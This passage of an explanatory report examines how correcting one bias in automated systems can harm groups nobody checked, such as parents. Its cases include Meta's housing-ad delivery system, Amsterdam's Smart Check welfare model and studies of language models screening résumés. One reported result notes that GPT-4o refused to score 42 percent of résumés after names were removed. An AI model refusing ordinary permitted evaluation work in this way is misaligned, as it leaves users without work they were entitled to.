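Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler correction. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. In another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people of each race and gender, at a lower cost per person.

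They don't offer this as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of viewers when some groups cost more to reach. Most advertisers also don't know the race and gender of their audience, although Meta could split the budget for them using its own estimates. The comparison does show that an audience can be balanced without the loss of reach that the VRS caused.

Splitting the budget also reserves money for each intersectional subgroup, so the platform can't balance men and women overall while spending nothing on Black women. But the method protects only the groups that get their own campaign. Within the campaign for white women, for example, the platform could still spend the whole $5 on those who cost the least to reach. Splitting by parental status as well would require eight campaigns of $2.50 each.

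### Intersectional subgroups, parents and disabled people

The VRS calculated variance separately for race and gender, and the compliance targets were also separate. If half of the eligible showings go to each race and half to each gender, an advertisement shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, would have a variance of zero on both measures, as in the extreme version of the four-cell table. The system might not produce this pattern in practice, but meeting the targets would not rule it out.

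In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide based on Imana and colleagues' evaluation, Ebadolahi (2025) criticises Meta's system for not covering disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics. The system doesn't cover familial status either. The Fair Housing Act protects parents and disabled people, and the settlement lists them among the groups that housing advertisers may not target, but nobody had to check whether the advertisements reached them.

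The system could harm mothers in the same way as the employer's correction, by raising a landlord's bids for women only enough to win the cheapest auctions. It also resembles the learner that Dwork and Ilvento warn about, because it adjusts bids based on totals for whole groups.

However, this might not happen. The VRS received a summary of each viewer, so it may have treated some women differently from others, but Meta has published too little to show whether that would help or hurt mothers. Parents may also be more likely than other people to click on advertisements for larger homes, which would help a landlord win auctions to reach parents. If the VRS reduces the total number of viewers, mothers could lose more or less than their share of the showings.

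No published test measures any of this, so the case is not evidence that the VRS harmed mothers. It does show that a deployed correction can meet its targets without anyone knowing how it affects mothers.

An outside researcher would have trouble finding this out, because the paired-campaign method needs lists of people whose relevant characteristic is known. The voter records that Imana and colleagues used to identify their audiences' race and gender are not an obvious source of information about who has children. Housing advertisers could not easily investigate or correct the problem either, because the settlement kept parental categories out of their targeting options.

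Meta is better placed than either of them to measure delivery to parents. It has sorted users into categories such as "New Moms" to sell advertising, and it still lets advertisers target other kinds of advertisement by family status. It could use the same information to estimate parents' eligible and delivery ratios and report only the totals, as it did for race. Those estimates would also contain errors, but the parties to the settlement had already accepted estimates for race.

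## Amsterdam's welfare screening model and full-time parents

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged too many people with non-Western nationalities, so the city retrained it. The correction nearly closed the nationality gap, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. Journalists noticed the change because the city agreed to run their tests on its records.

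Unlike in Dwork and Ilvento's mothers example, no competitor was bidding for anyone. The side effect arose inside a single model.

### From application to investigation

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). When the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, it hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

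Amsterdam also wanted to avoid repeating earlier failures. The city had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted parenthood and gender as risk factors. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can see what produced a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

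According to the Algorithm Register's official entry, *Researchworthiness*, a flagged application went through three further steps. One enforcement employee checked whether it really deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The figures below therefore show whom the model flagged, not who lost benefits.

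### Four measures of one model

In this case a "positive" is a flag, which nobody wants. The city had to decide what counted as a fair distribution of wrongful flags. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several measures using the original model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality. The last two rows below are calculated from the published figures.

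| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, among everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Needed investigating, among everyone | 47.0% | 59.7% |
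| True positive rate: flagged, among those who needed investigating | 44.4% | 59.2% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of the four published measures. On the fourth, the false discovery rate, it looks worse for Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear the same amount of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

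The chosen measure has a weakness when groups differ in the share of people who need investigating. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70 percent, the same as the Dutch figure. Only 40.3 percent of the non-Dutch group did not need investigating, so their false positive rate would be 13.70 / 40.3, or 34 percent, compared with 26 percent for Dutch people. The model would be fair by this measure, but non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still be more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts.

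About half of the people in the table needed investigating, but the city's caseworkers flagged only around 7 percent of welfare recipients. The table probably describes cases that someone had already found suspicious, in which case its percentages are not rates for ordinary applicants.

### Why the measures conflict

The rates in the table are linked. Let p be the share of a group that needs investigating, TPR the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate. Correct flags make up TPR × p of the group. For each correct flag there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the false positive share, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share that does not need investigating, gives

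FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR).

For non-Dutch people this is 0.592 × 1.48 × 0.5, or about 0.44, as in the table.

Two groups with different values of p can't have the same TPR, FDR and FPR, except in special cases such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly. If their TPR and FDR are equal, the group in which more people need investigating must have the higher FPR. In the table, p / (1 − p) is 0.89 for Dutch people and 1.48 for non-Dutch people, so the non-Dutch FPR would be about 1.7 times the Dutch FPR.

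Lighthouse Reports goes further and states that narrowing one gap will always widen another when the true rates differ. This is too strong. Suppose the city had cancelled a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch people:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch before | Non-Dutch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 39.8% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 32.9% |
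| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 44.4% |

Four gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same. Nobody would recommend this as a policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and discards correct flags as well as wrong ones. But it disproves the claim that improving one measure must always worsen another. A model that made fewer mistakes about everyone could also narrow several gaps at once.

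Once the true positive rates are equal, the formula doesn't allow both the false positive rates and the false discovery rates to be equal too. Cutting the non-Dutch false positive rate further, from 32.9 to 25.9 percent, while still finding 44.4 percent of the people who need investigating, would lower the non-Dutch false discovery rate to about 28 percent and widen the gap in false discovery rates from 6 points to 11. Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern in Amsterdam, where the correction narrowed the gap in false positive rates while the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially.

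### How the city reweighted its data

In May 2022 the city examined how the original model had handled applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators had rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, tended to wrongly flag more women and more Dutch nationals.

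The city responded by reweighting the training data. A weight sets how much a past case counts in training, so a case with a weight of 2 counts as if it appeared twice. The city raised the weights of Western people who had needed investigating and of non-Western people who had not. It lowered the weights of the other two groups.

Lighthouse Reports describes the direction of each change but not the city's actual weights. A standard method is to choose weights that make nationality and the need for investigation statistically unrelated. With 1,000 invented cases, it works like this:

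| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, did not | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, did not | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

Before weighting, 40 percent of the Western cases and 60 percent of the non-Western cases needed investigating. Afterwards both figures are 50 percent.

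Nationality is not an input to the model, but reweighting changes what the model learns from the other features. In a hypothetical example, three quarters of the non-Western people and one quarter of the Western people have several past addresses, and within each group this feature is unrelated to who needs investigating. In the unweighted data, 55 percent of people with the feature need investigating, compared with 45 percent of people without it, so the model would treat it as a warning sign. In the weighted data both figures are 50 percent, so the model would learn to ignore it.

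That is the intended effect. But while people with the feature now get lower scores, people without it get higher ones. If full-time parents rarely had several past addresses, the correction would raise their scores, and some would cross the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam. The example only illustrates how a change aimed at nationality bias can affect a group the city never mentioned.

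The reweighting worked by the city's own measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised the city, warned officials that the reweighted model could still discriminate against women with a migration background, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

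### Full-time parents

The model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children before the reweighting, and the difference was larger afterwards. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city seems to have made the model less fair to parents by making it fairer on migration background.

After the story appeared, a city spokesperson told the journalists that Amsterdam's bias analysis "did not look at whether a benefit applicant had children or not." The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) tells staff to begin a bias analysis by imagining which groups a system might harm, so staff could have added parents. But its list of 20 protected attributes includes pregnancy and civil status but not parenthood. The city had the information, since it later calculated separate results for full-time and part-time parents.

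A correction can widen the gap without harming parents. Suppose the model at first flags 30 percent of the parents who did nothing wrong and 20 percent of the other people who did nothing wrong. The gap grows from 10 points to 15 if the parents' rate rises to 35 percent, or if it stays the same and the other rate falls to 15 percent. In the first case, the correction exposes more parents to needless investigations. In the second, it helps everyone except parents, much as the employer's higher bids helped every woman except new mothers. Lighthouse Reports describes the change in the gap without giving figures, and its description fits either case.

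Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error, so it is also unclear whether the change is larger than chance would produce. The groups in the data may be fairly small. The smallest group that fits all the published percentages for non-Dutch people has 345 members. In a group of that size, the model would have wrongly flagged 61 of the 139 people who did not need investigating, a false positive rate of 43.88 percent with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the group of full-time parents was of similar size or smaller, a shift of a few points would be weak evidence of a real change.

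Even exact totals might not show whether an increase in wrongly flagged parents was due to chance. Suppose there were 100 full-time parents who did not need investigating, and the model flagged 40 of them before the correction and 45 after. If the only change was five newly flagged parents, an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. If the correction instead flagged 15 new parents and cleared 10 others, the figure would be about 42 percent. The totals are the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require comparing each parent's result under the two versions of the model.

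Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing which of the unflagged people had done nothing wrong, which can't be learned by rechecking only the flagged applications. The city's preferred measure avoids this problem because it needs only the number of wrongful flags and the size of each group.

The finding about parents is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but not yet firm evidence that the correction harmed them. The journalists compared two versions of one model, which makes it more plausible that the correction caused the change than if they had compared two different periods.

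### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's own pages list an April start.

The biases appeared to reverse. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. These results concern one version of the model on new applicants, whereas the finding about parents compares the model before and after reweighting. The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city's documents had not mentioned.

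The City of Amsterdam and Lighthouse Reports disagree about how well the model performed. According to the city, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick out applications that deserved one. If so, needless investigations should have risen. Lighthouse Reports' account seems more reliable because it is more specific and draws on detailed results that the city supplied.

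The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, so the model's scores reflected that rate. If the true rate among new applicants was 7 percent and the features were as informative as before, a score of 0.56 would correspond to about a 9 percent chance that the application needed investigating. Raising the threshold would have flagged fewer applications.

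### Why the biases might have reversed

It is harder to explain why the model started to wrongly flag different groups. The city may have overcorrected for nationality, since weights that are too strong would shift wrongful flags from non-Dutch to Dutch applicants. But the same weights had produced nearly equal results in tests before the pilot, so something else must have changed too. Overcorrection also doesn't explain the result for women, because the city had not reweighted by gender and the earlier tests still showed the bias against men after the reweighting.

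The people who applied for welfare in mid-2023 may have differed from those in the past investigations, and a model balanced on one population can be unbalanced on another. This could explain both reversals, but there is no published comparison of the two populations.

The pilot wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants than of non-Dutch ones, although the lower share of applicants who needed investigating would, by itself, have had the opposite effect. In the earlier table, the non-Dutch false positive share is held down because relatively few non-Dutch people had done nothing wrong. Among ordinary applicants, the great majority of both groups have done nothing wrong, so this effect almost disappears. A model that had equalised the false positive share on the old cases, and kept the same false positive rates, would then wrongly flag a larger share of non-Dutch applicants.

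The labels may also be at fault. The city admitted that its labelling process was open to interpretation, and a flag counts as wrongful only if an investigator decides that the application was fine. If investigators gave Dutch applicants the benefit of the doubt more often, more of the flags on them would count as wrongful, and the model would appear biased against Dutch people even if it had flagged both groups equally well. The same problem could explain why the caseworkers' record seemed to show a bias against Dutch nationals. Biased labels in the training data could also have taught the model to repeat the investigators' mistakes.

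Finally, the pilot was small enough for chance to matter. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of about 22 percent. If the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large would still appear about 15 percent of the time. With 160 men and 196 women wrongly flagged, that chance would fall to about 3 percent. So the reported percentage could be either weak or fairly strong evidence that the model treated the sexes differently, depending on the underlying counts.

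The city called its own bias analysis of the pilot inconclusive because it could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect. "Inconclusive" reasonably describes the evidence on why the biases reversed. Lighthouse Reports also considers the decline in performance hard to attribute to a cause.

If the original version of the model also flagged too many women and Dutch nationals among the pilot applications, the weights could not be the main cause. The city did calculate results for both versions on the pilot data. But investigators had examined the applications that the reweighted model flagged, so information about people whom only the original would have flagged may be less reliable.

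### Tests that outsiders wrote and the city ran

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in January 2023. The city quickly handed over the model and its documentation, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing records of individual applicants.

The journalists and the city agreed on a workaround, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists sent their code and tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. These covered eight characteristics, including Dutch nationality, gender and full-time parenthood. For each characteristic, the city supplied results from the training and test data, the earlier trial and the pilot, including results for the model before and after reweighting.

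Guidehouse, the firm that reviewed Meta's housing system, could use only the totals Meta chose to supply. In Amsterdam, outsiders decided what to count, which is how parents were included. No applicant's record left the city, and the city did not have to decide in advance that parenthood mattered.

The method was slow and depended on trust, since the journalists could not check whether the officials ran the tests correctly or returned the true results. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

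Lighthouse Reports is more concerned that the city could not reproduce its own split of past cases into training and test sets. A model tends to do better on cases it has already learned from, so a different split can change its measured error rates. The new results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall pattern was the same. These problems make any small change for parents harder to interpret.

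The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, so they can show that the model treated parents differently, but not whether the wrongful flags fell mainly on mothers, migrant parents or parents with Dutch nationality. The city could have checked this with one more set of tests, though some of the groups might have been very small.

### The decision to stop

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from the start. Its objections led the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the model. It argued that so few applications were fraudulent that screening everyone's data was disproportionate. In November 2023, De Zwart also recommended stopping the project.

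Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The City of Amsterdam says it did so because it could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Some people who worked on Smart Check had wanted about another year to test and improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

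Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that returning to caseworkers was itself a decision to accept a biased process. It is unknown whether parents are better off, because the city did not consider who had children when it analyzed the caseworkers' decisions.

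## Experiments that correct one bias and measure the others

Amsterdam's figures did not show whether the gap for parents widened because of the correction or by chance. Researchers who work with public datasets can repeat a correction many times and measure its effect on people it did not target. They have found that side effects are common with some corrections and rare with others. Almost all of this evidence concerns attributes that the datasets record, such as race and sex.

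### Correcting for one attribute and measuring another

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 published bias mitigation methods on five datasets that fairness researchers often use. Models trained on the largest, with 48,843 people, predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The others concern reoffending by criminal defendants, missed payments by bank customers and, in two cases, the use of healthcare. The protected attributes are sex and age in the bank data and sex and race in the other four datasets.

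The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset, corrected for bias on one attribute and measured the gap between groups on the other. They used three measures. Demographic parity compares the groups' overall rates of favourable predictions, and equal opportunity compares those rates among people whose true outcome was favourable. The third measure averages the equal-opportunity gap with the same gap among people whose true outcome was unfavourable. Ten combinations of dataset and target attribute, four models and three measures gave 120 scenarios for each mitigation, and the researchers averaged each scenario's result over 20 runs.

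On average, the gap for the other attribute widened in 57.5 percent of scenarios, though a mitigation with no effect on that attribute would still widen the gap about half the time through random variation. A more useful figure is 29.1 percent, the share of scenarios in which the gap widened by an amount that was both statistically significant and "large". Chance would produce about 1 percent if the runs were independent.

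A "large" increase here means that a randomly picked run with the mitigation would have a wider gap than a randomly picked run without it at least 71 percent of the time. It depends on how consistently the gap widened, not by how many points, so a gap that grew from 4 points to 4.5 could qualify if the runs varied little.

The average also hides big differences between mitigations. These are six of the 11:

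| Mitigation | What it changes | Other gap widened | Widened with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta fair classifier (unrelated to the company) | Training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Reject option classification | Borderline predictions | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE | Training data, mainly by adding synthetic people | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| FairMask | Protected attribute in the data the model is tested on | 50.0% | 18.3% |
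| Equalised odds processing | Final predictions | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Reweighting | Weight of each training case | 49.2% | 2.5% |

Five of the 11 mitigations had large harmful effects in fewer than 5 percent of scenarios. One was reweighting, the kind of correction Amsterdam used. This makes a side effect in Amsterdam somewhat less likely, but the city may have used a different formula for its weights, and Chen and colleagues did not test any dataset that recorded parenthood.

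### How closing one gap widens another

Reject option classification changes only the predictions the model is unsure about, giving the favourable outcome to members of the worse-off group and the unfavourable one to members of the better-off group. Chen and colleagues point out that when the model favours both men and white people, the uncertain cases tend to be white women and non-white men, who each have one favoured characteristic.

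Suppose there are 100 people in each combination of race and sex. The model accepts every white man, no non-white women, and half of the people in the other two groups, all of whom are borderline. The operator then corrects for sex:

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 100% | 100% |
| White women | 50% | 100% |
| Non-white men | 50% | 0% |
| Non-white women | 0% | 0% |
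| Men / women | 75% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
| White / non-white | 75% / 25% | 100% / 0% |

After the correction, the gap between men and women has disappeared, but the gap between white and non-white people has doubled. Non-white women, who were worst off to begin with, have gained nothing, even though the correction was meant to help women.

Fair-SMOTE can cause the same problem through the training data. It blends real people's records to create synthetic people until the four combinations of sex and good or bad outcome are equally common. Suppose the data contain 100 women with good outcomes and 300 people in each of the other three groups. Each group of 300 is half white and half Black, but 80 of the 100 women with good outcomes are white. Fair-SMOTE adds 200 synthetic women with good outcomes, and if they have the same racial mix as the real ones, 160 of them are white.

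Before the addition, 43 percent of the white people and 36 percent of the Black people in the data had a good outcome. Afterwards, 57 and 41 percent did, so the racial gap grew from about 7 points to 15. A model trained on these data can learn a stronger association between being white and success, even though success is now equally common among men and women.

### When the attributes are correlated

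In the first example, the racial gap widened because of people in the better-off group on one attribute and the worse-off group on the other. If every man were white and every woman non-white, there would be no such people, and closing one gap would close the other. Chen and colleagues therefore expected less harm where the two attributes were more positively correlated, meaning the better-off groups overlapped more.

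Their results fit this idea. The bank data had the most negative correlation, at −0.069, and the gap for the other attribute widened in 84.1 percent of scenarios when the correction targeted sex and in 76.5 percent when it targeted age. In the reoffending data, where the correlation was 0.068, the figures were 40.9 and 33.3 percent. Across all ten combinations of dataset and target, overlap and harm had a statistically significant rank correlation of −0.64.

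This is weaker evidence than it appears. Every correlation between attributes was close to zero (the highest was 0.101), and the ten combinations came from only five datasets. If you average the two results for each dataset, the rank correlation falls to −0.5, and with five points a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance 45 percent of the time. The correlation between attributes also doesn't easily explain why the gap widened in about 69 percent of scenarios in one of the two healthcare datasets and 50 percent in the other, since it was almost identical in both.

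Correcting one bias can worsen another even when the two attributes are positively correlated. In the earlier calculation for the job advertisement, the correlation between being a woman and being a new mother is 0.33, far higher than in any of Chen and colleagues' datasets. Yet the employer's correction widened the gap between new mothers and everyone else from 50 points to about 56.

An operator who has data on both attributes can usually correct for them together. When Chen and colleagues did this, reweighting narrowed the largest gap between intersectional subgroups in 90.0 percent of scenarios, FairMask in 93.3 percent and MAAT in 98.3 percent, but reject option classification did so in only 6.7 percent. Across all 11 mitigations, correcting for both attributes reduced accuracy only slightly more than correcting for one, by an average of 2.4 percent compared with 2.1 percent. However,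 the operator has to know which second attribute to include and have it on record.

### A later test with smaller side effects

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, had more reassuring results when they tested seven mitigations on ten similar tasks with six kinds of model. Five of the mitigations, including two versions of their own method, changed the gap for the other attribute by less than 5 percent on average. The other two, Fair-SMOTE and a related method, FairGenerate, which also creates synthetic people, increased the other attribute's gap in favourable predictions by 97 and 111 percent.

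The two studies agree about Fair-SMOTE, and their other apparent disagreements come partly from what they measured. Chen and colleagues counted how often the other gap widened, while Xiao and colleagues averaged how much it changed. A method that widens the gap by a fifth on half of the tasks and narrows it by a fifth on the other half has an average effect of zero, but an operator with only one system would see the gap either widen or narrow. This may be why FairMask looks harmless in the later study, although it had large harmful effects in 18.3 percent of scenarios in the earlier one. The later study also reports relative changes, so a doubled gap could be a rise from 2 points to 4 or from 20 to 40.

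Xiao and colleagues' own method helps explain why some corrections have few side effects. It changes the recorded sex of some men with good outcomes to female in the training data, rather than adding people. In the example above, relabelling 100 of the 300 successful men as women leaves 500 people of each sex, with a 40 percent success rate for both. Nobody's race or outcome has changed, so the racial gap in the data remains at about 7 points. Changing only recorded sex also limits what the method can do for people it doesn't target. If a model already disadvantages parents, for example, the correction does not address that.

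### Ten language models and a test of stereotypes

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four corrections to ten language models, aiming each correction at race, gender, religion and profession in turn. They measured all four kinds of bias each time, which gave 160 results for the targeted bias and 480 for the others.

One correction was a written instruction to avoid stereotypes. Two others subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates phrases such as "he is" and "she is", one at a single layer and the other at the last five. The fourth, BiasEdit, changed some of the model's weights to make stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally likely.

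The researchers measured bias with StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with three possible continuations each. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for instance, the stereotyped continuation is that he doesn't speak English. The anti-stereotyped one is that he went to college and is a teacher, and the unrelated one is that dogs have funny tails. The model's probabilities for these sentences give two scores:

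- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more likely than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50.
- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it finds at least one of those two more likely than the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.

A combined score, called ICAT, rewards a model for doing well on both:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

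A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50, or 72.

The corrections significantly improved the combined score for the targeted bias in 20.6 percent of cases and significantly worsened the score for the other biases in 31.5 percent. Corrections aimed at race, for example, lowered the average score by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. Those aimed at profession lowered the profession score by 3.16.

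A correction can lower the combined score without increasing stereotyping. If it brought the example model's SS to a perfect 50 but reduced its LMS to 70, the combined score would fall from 72 to 70. Some of the reported harm is probably of this kind, since the LMS fell in seven of the ten models. This still leaves users worse off, but it doesn't shift bias from one group to another.

Many of the corrections also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5 percent of experiments, but the other three did so in only 35 to 45 percent. An operator who checked the targeted bias would presumably have rejected the failures, so the experiments that matter most here are those in which the targeted score improved while another got worse. Chand and colleagues describe this outcome as frequent, though the 31.5 percent figure also includes failed corrections.

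Religious bias showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when a correction targeted a different bias. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion in ways closely tied to race and gender. They acknowledge that the small sample could also explain the large changes. StereoSet has only 78 usable examples about religion, compared with 976 about race, so one changed answer moves the stereotype score for religion by 1.3 points.

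These percentages may not apply to the models that companies use now. The ten models tested had between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and included old ones such as GPT-Neo and Llama 2. Smaller models generally lost more coherence, so the same correction might harm a large model less. Critics have also questioned whether some of StereoSet's sentences express harmful stereotypes. And the test measures which sentence a model rates as more likely, which may be a poor guide to whether it would reject someone's job application.

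### Résumés that mention children, pregnancy or caste

Tests of résumé screening come closer to a real decision. Researchers change one detail in a résumé, such as the name, and see whether a language model's assessment changes.

In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and an early version of Claude whether the applicant in each of 334 résumés suited a job category. The researchers varied the names to suggest race and gender. In other versions, they added a note that the applicant had spent two years on maternity or paternity leave, or that she was pregnant.

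They found no significant differences by race or gender. But Claude was significantly less likely to recognise suitable applicants who mentioned maternity leave or pregnancy, while Bard treated them much like everyone else. The bias mostly disappeared when Claude summarised the résumés and then judged the summaries, even though at least 80 percent of the relevant summaries still mentioned the pregnancy.

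Frermann, Njoto and colleagues (2023), in *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, found a similar pattern in ChatGPT. It scored men and women equally, but gave lower scores to both mothers and fathers with a parental-leave gap in all six occupations tested.

Some of the same researchers later sent made-up applications to real employers. *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi-Automated Hiring Systems* (2025), by Njoto, Cheong and colleagues, covered 211 American job advertisements. Fathers who had taken extended leave fared worst, followed by mothers who had done so. A sex-plus comparison of mothers with fathers would therefore have suggested that mothers were doing relatively well. Both software and people influenced the responses, and the study can't separate how much each contributed to the penalty.

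A model's statements about applicants with employment gaps may be a poor guide to how it would score them. In *BiasLab* (2026), responses from all ten models tested leaned towards the view that people with such gaps perform as well as others, but the test covered only expressed opinions and included no résumés to assess.

An audit of race and gender would also miss caste bias. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, put Indian surnames on otherwise identical résumés and had four recent models score them. They compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, with other surnames and found no significant difference overall. Individual scores sometimes differed sharply. For example, one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened résumé. But the researchers picked out such pairs afterwards,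 and some favoured the protected group, so they may reflect erratic scoring more than caste bias. The earlier studies they summarise had mixed results. One found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another found no significant effect in interview transcripts.

None of these experiments compared a model before and after a correction. Veldanda et al. and Frermann et al. both suspect that developers had removed the more obvious biases and overlooked parenthood. If so, these models would pass an audit of race and gender while penalising parents. But the penalty could have been just as large before the developers intervened, in which case the correction missed an existing bias rather than causing the penalty.

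### Résumé corrections tested only on gender

Some indirect evidence suggests that developers' corrections changed how models treat applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 14 models and finds that GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models released from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. The newer models also either favoured Black applicants or showed no racial gap. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They hypothesise that the cause is the later stage of training, in which developers try to correct biases.

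In a 2025 experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. This result would fit either a bias correction that helped women but neglected an intersectional subgroup, or a bias against Black men that no correction ever affected. Comparing generations of models can't show which explanation is right, because developers change much more than their bias corrections between releases.

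Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested corrections for gender bias in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, with male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap. However, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to assess 42 percent of the résumés once the names were removed.

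However, Hoffstedde and colleagues measured only gender bias. Removing names could plausibly affect mothers differently from other women, because mentioning maternity leave still reveals an applicant's gender. Mothers might then keep any advantage the model gives women, along with any penalty for taking leave. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The missing experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could prepare matching résumés for mothers, fathers, and men and women without children, then have the same model score them with and without a gender correction. A drop in mothers' scores would show that the correction harmed them. The other scores would show whether a gap between mothers and another group had grown only because the other group benefited.

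### Two recorded attributes and one model

The tabular experiments also measure only gaps. As with the parents in Amsterdam, a wider gap doesn't show whether the worse-off group lost anything.

The choice of attributes also makes the untargeted groups unusually easy to find. Chen and colleagues' datasets record each person's sex and either race or age group, so the researchers could easily calculate the gap for the attribute they had not corrected. They could not have done this for new mothers, because the datasets don't identify them.

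These experiments also study one model at a time, with no rival advertiser, second lender or later stage of selection. Competition could make side effects more common than in these tests, or less common if rivals wanted the people the correction left out.

The percentages depend on the datasets, models and measures the researchers chose. A different selection of mitigation methods would have changed Chen and colleagues' 29.1 percent considerably, since six of the 11 accounted for about 95 percent of the large effects. An operator would learn more from the results for the method it plans to use, and more still from testing that method on its own data.

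## Searching recorded data for subgroups that are treated worse

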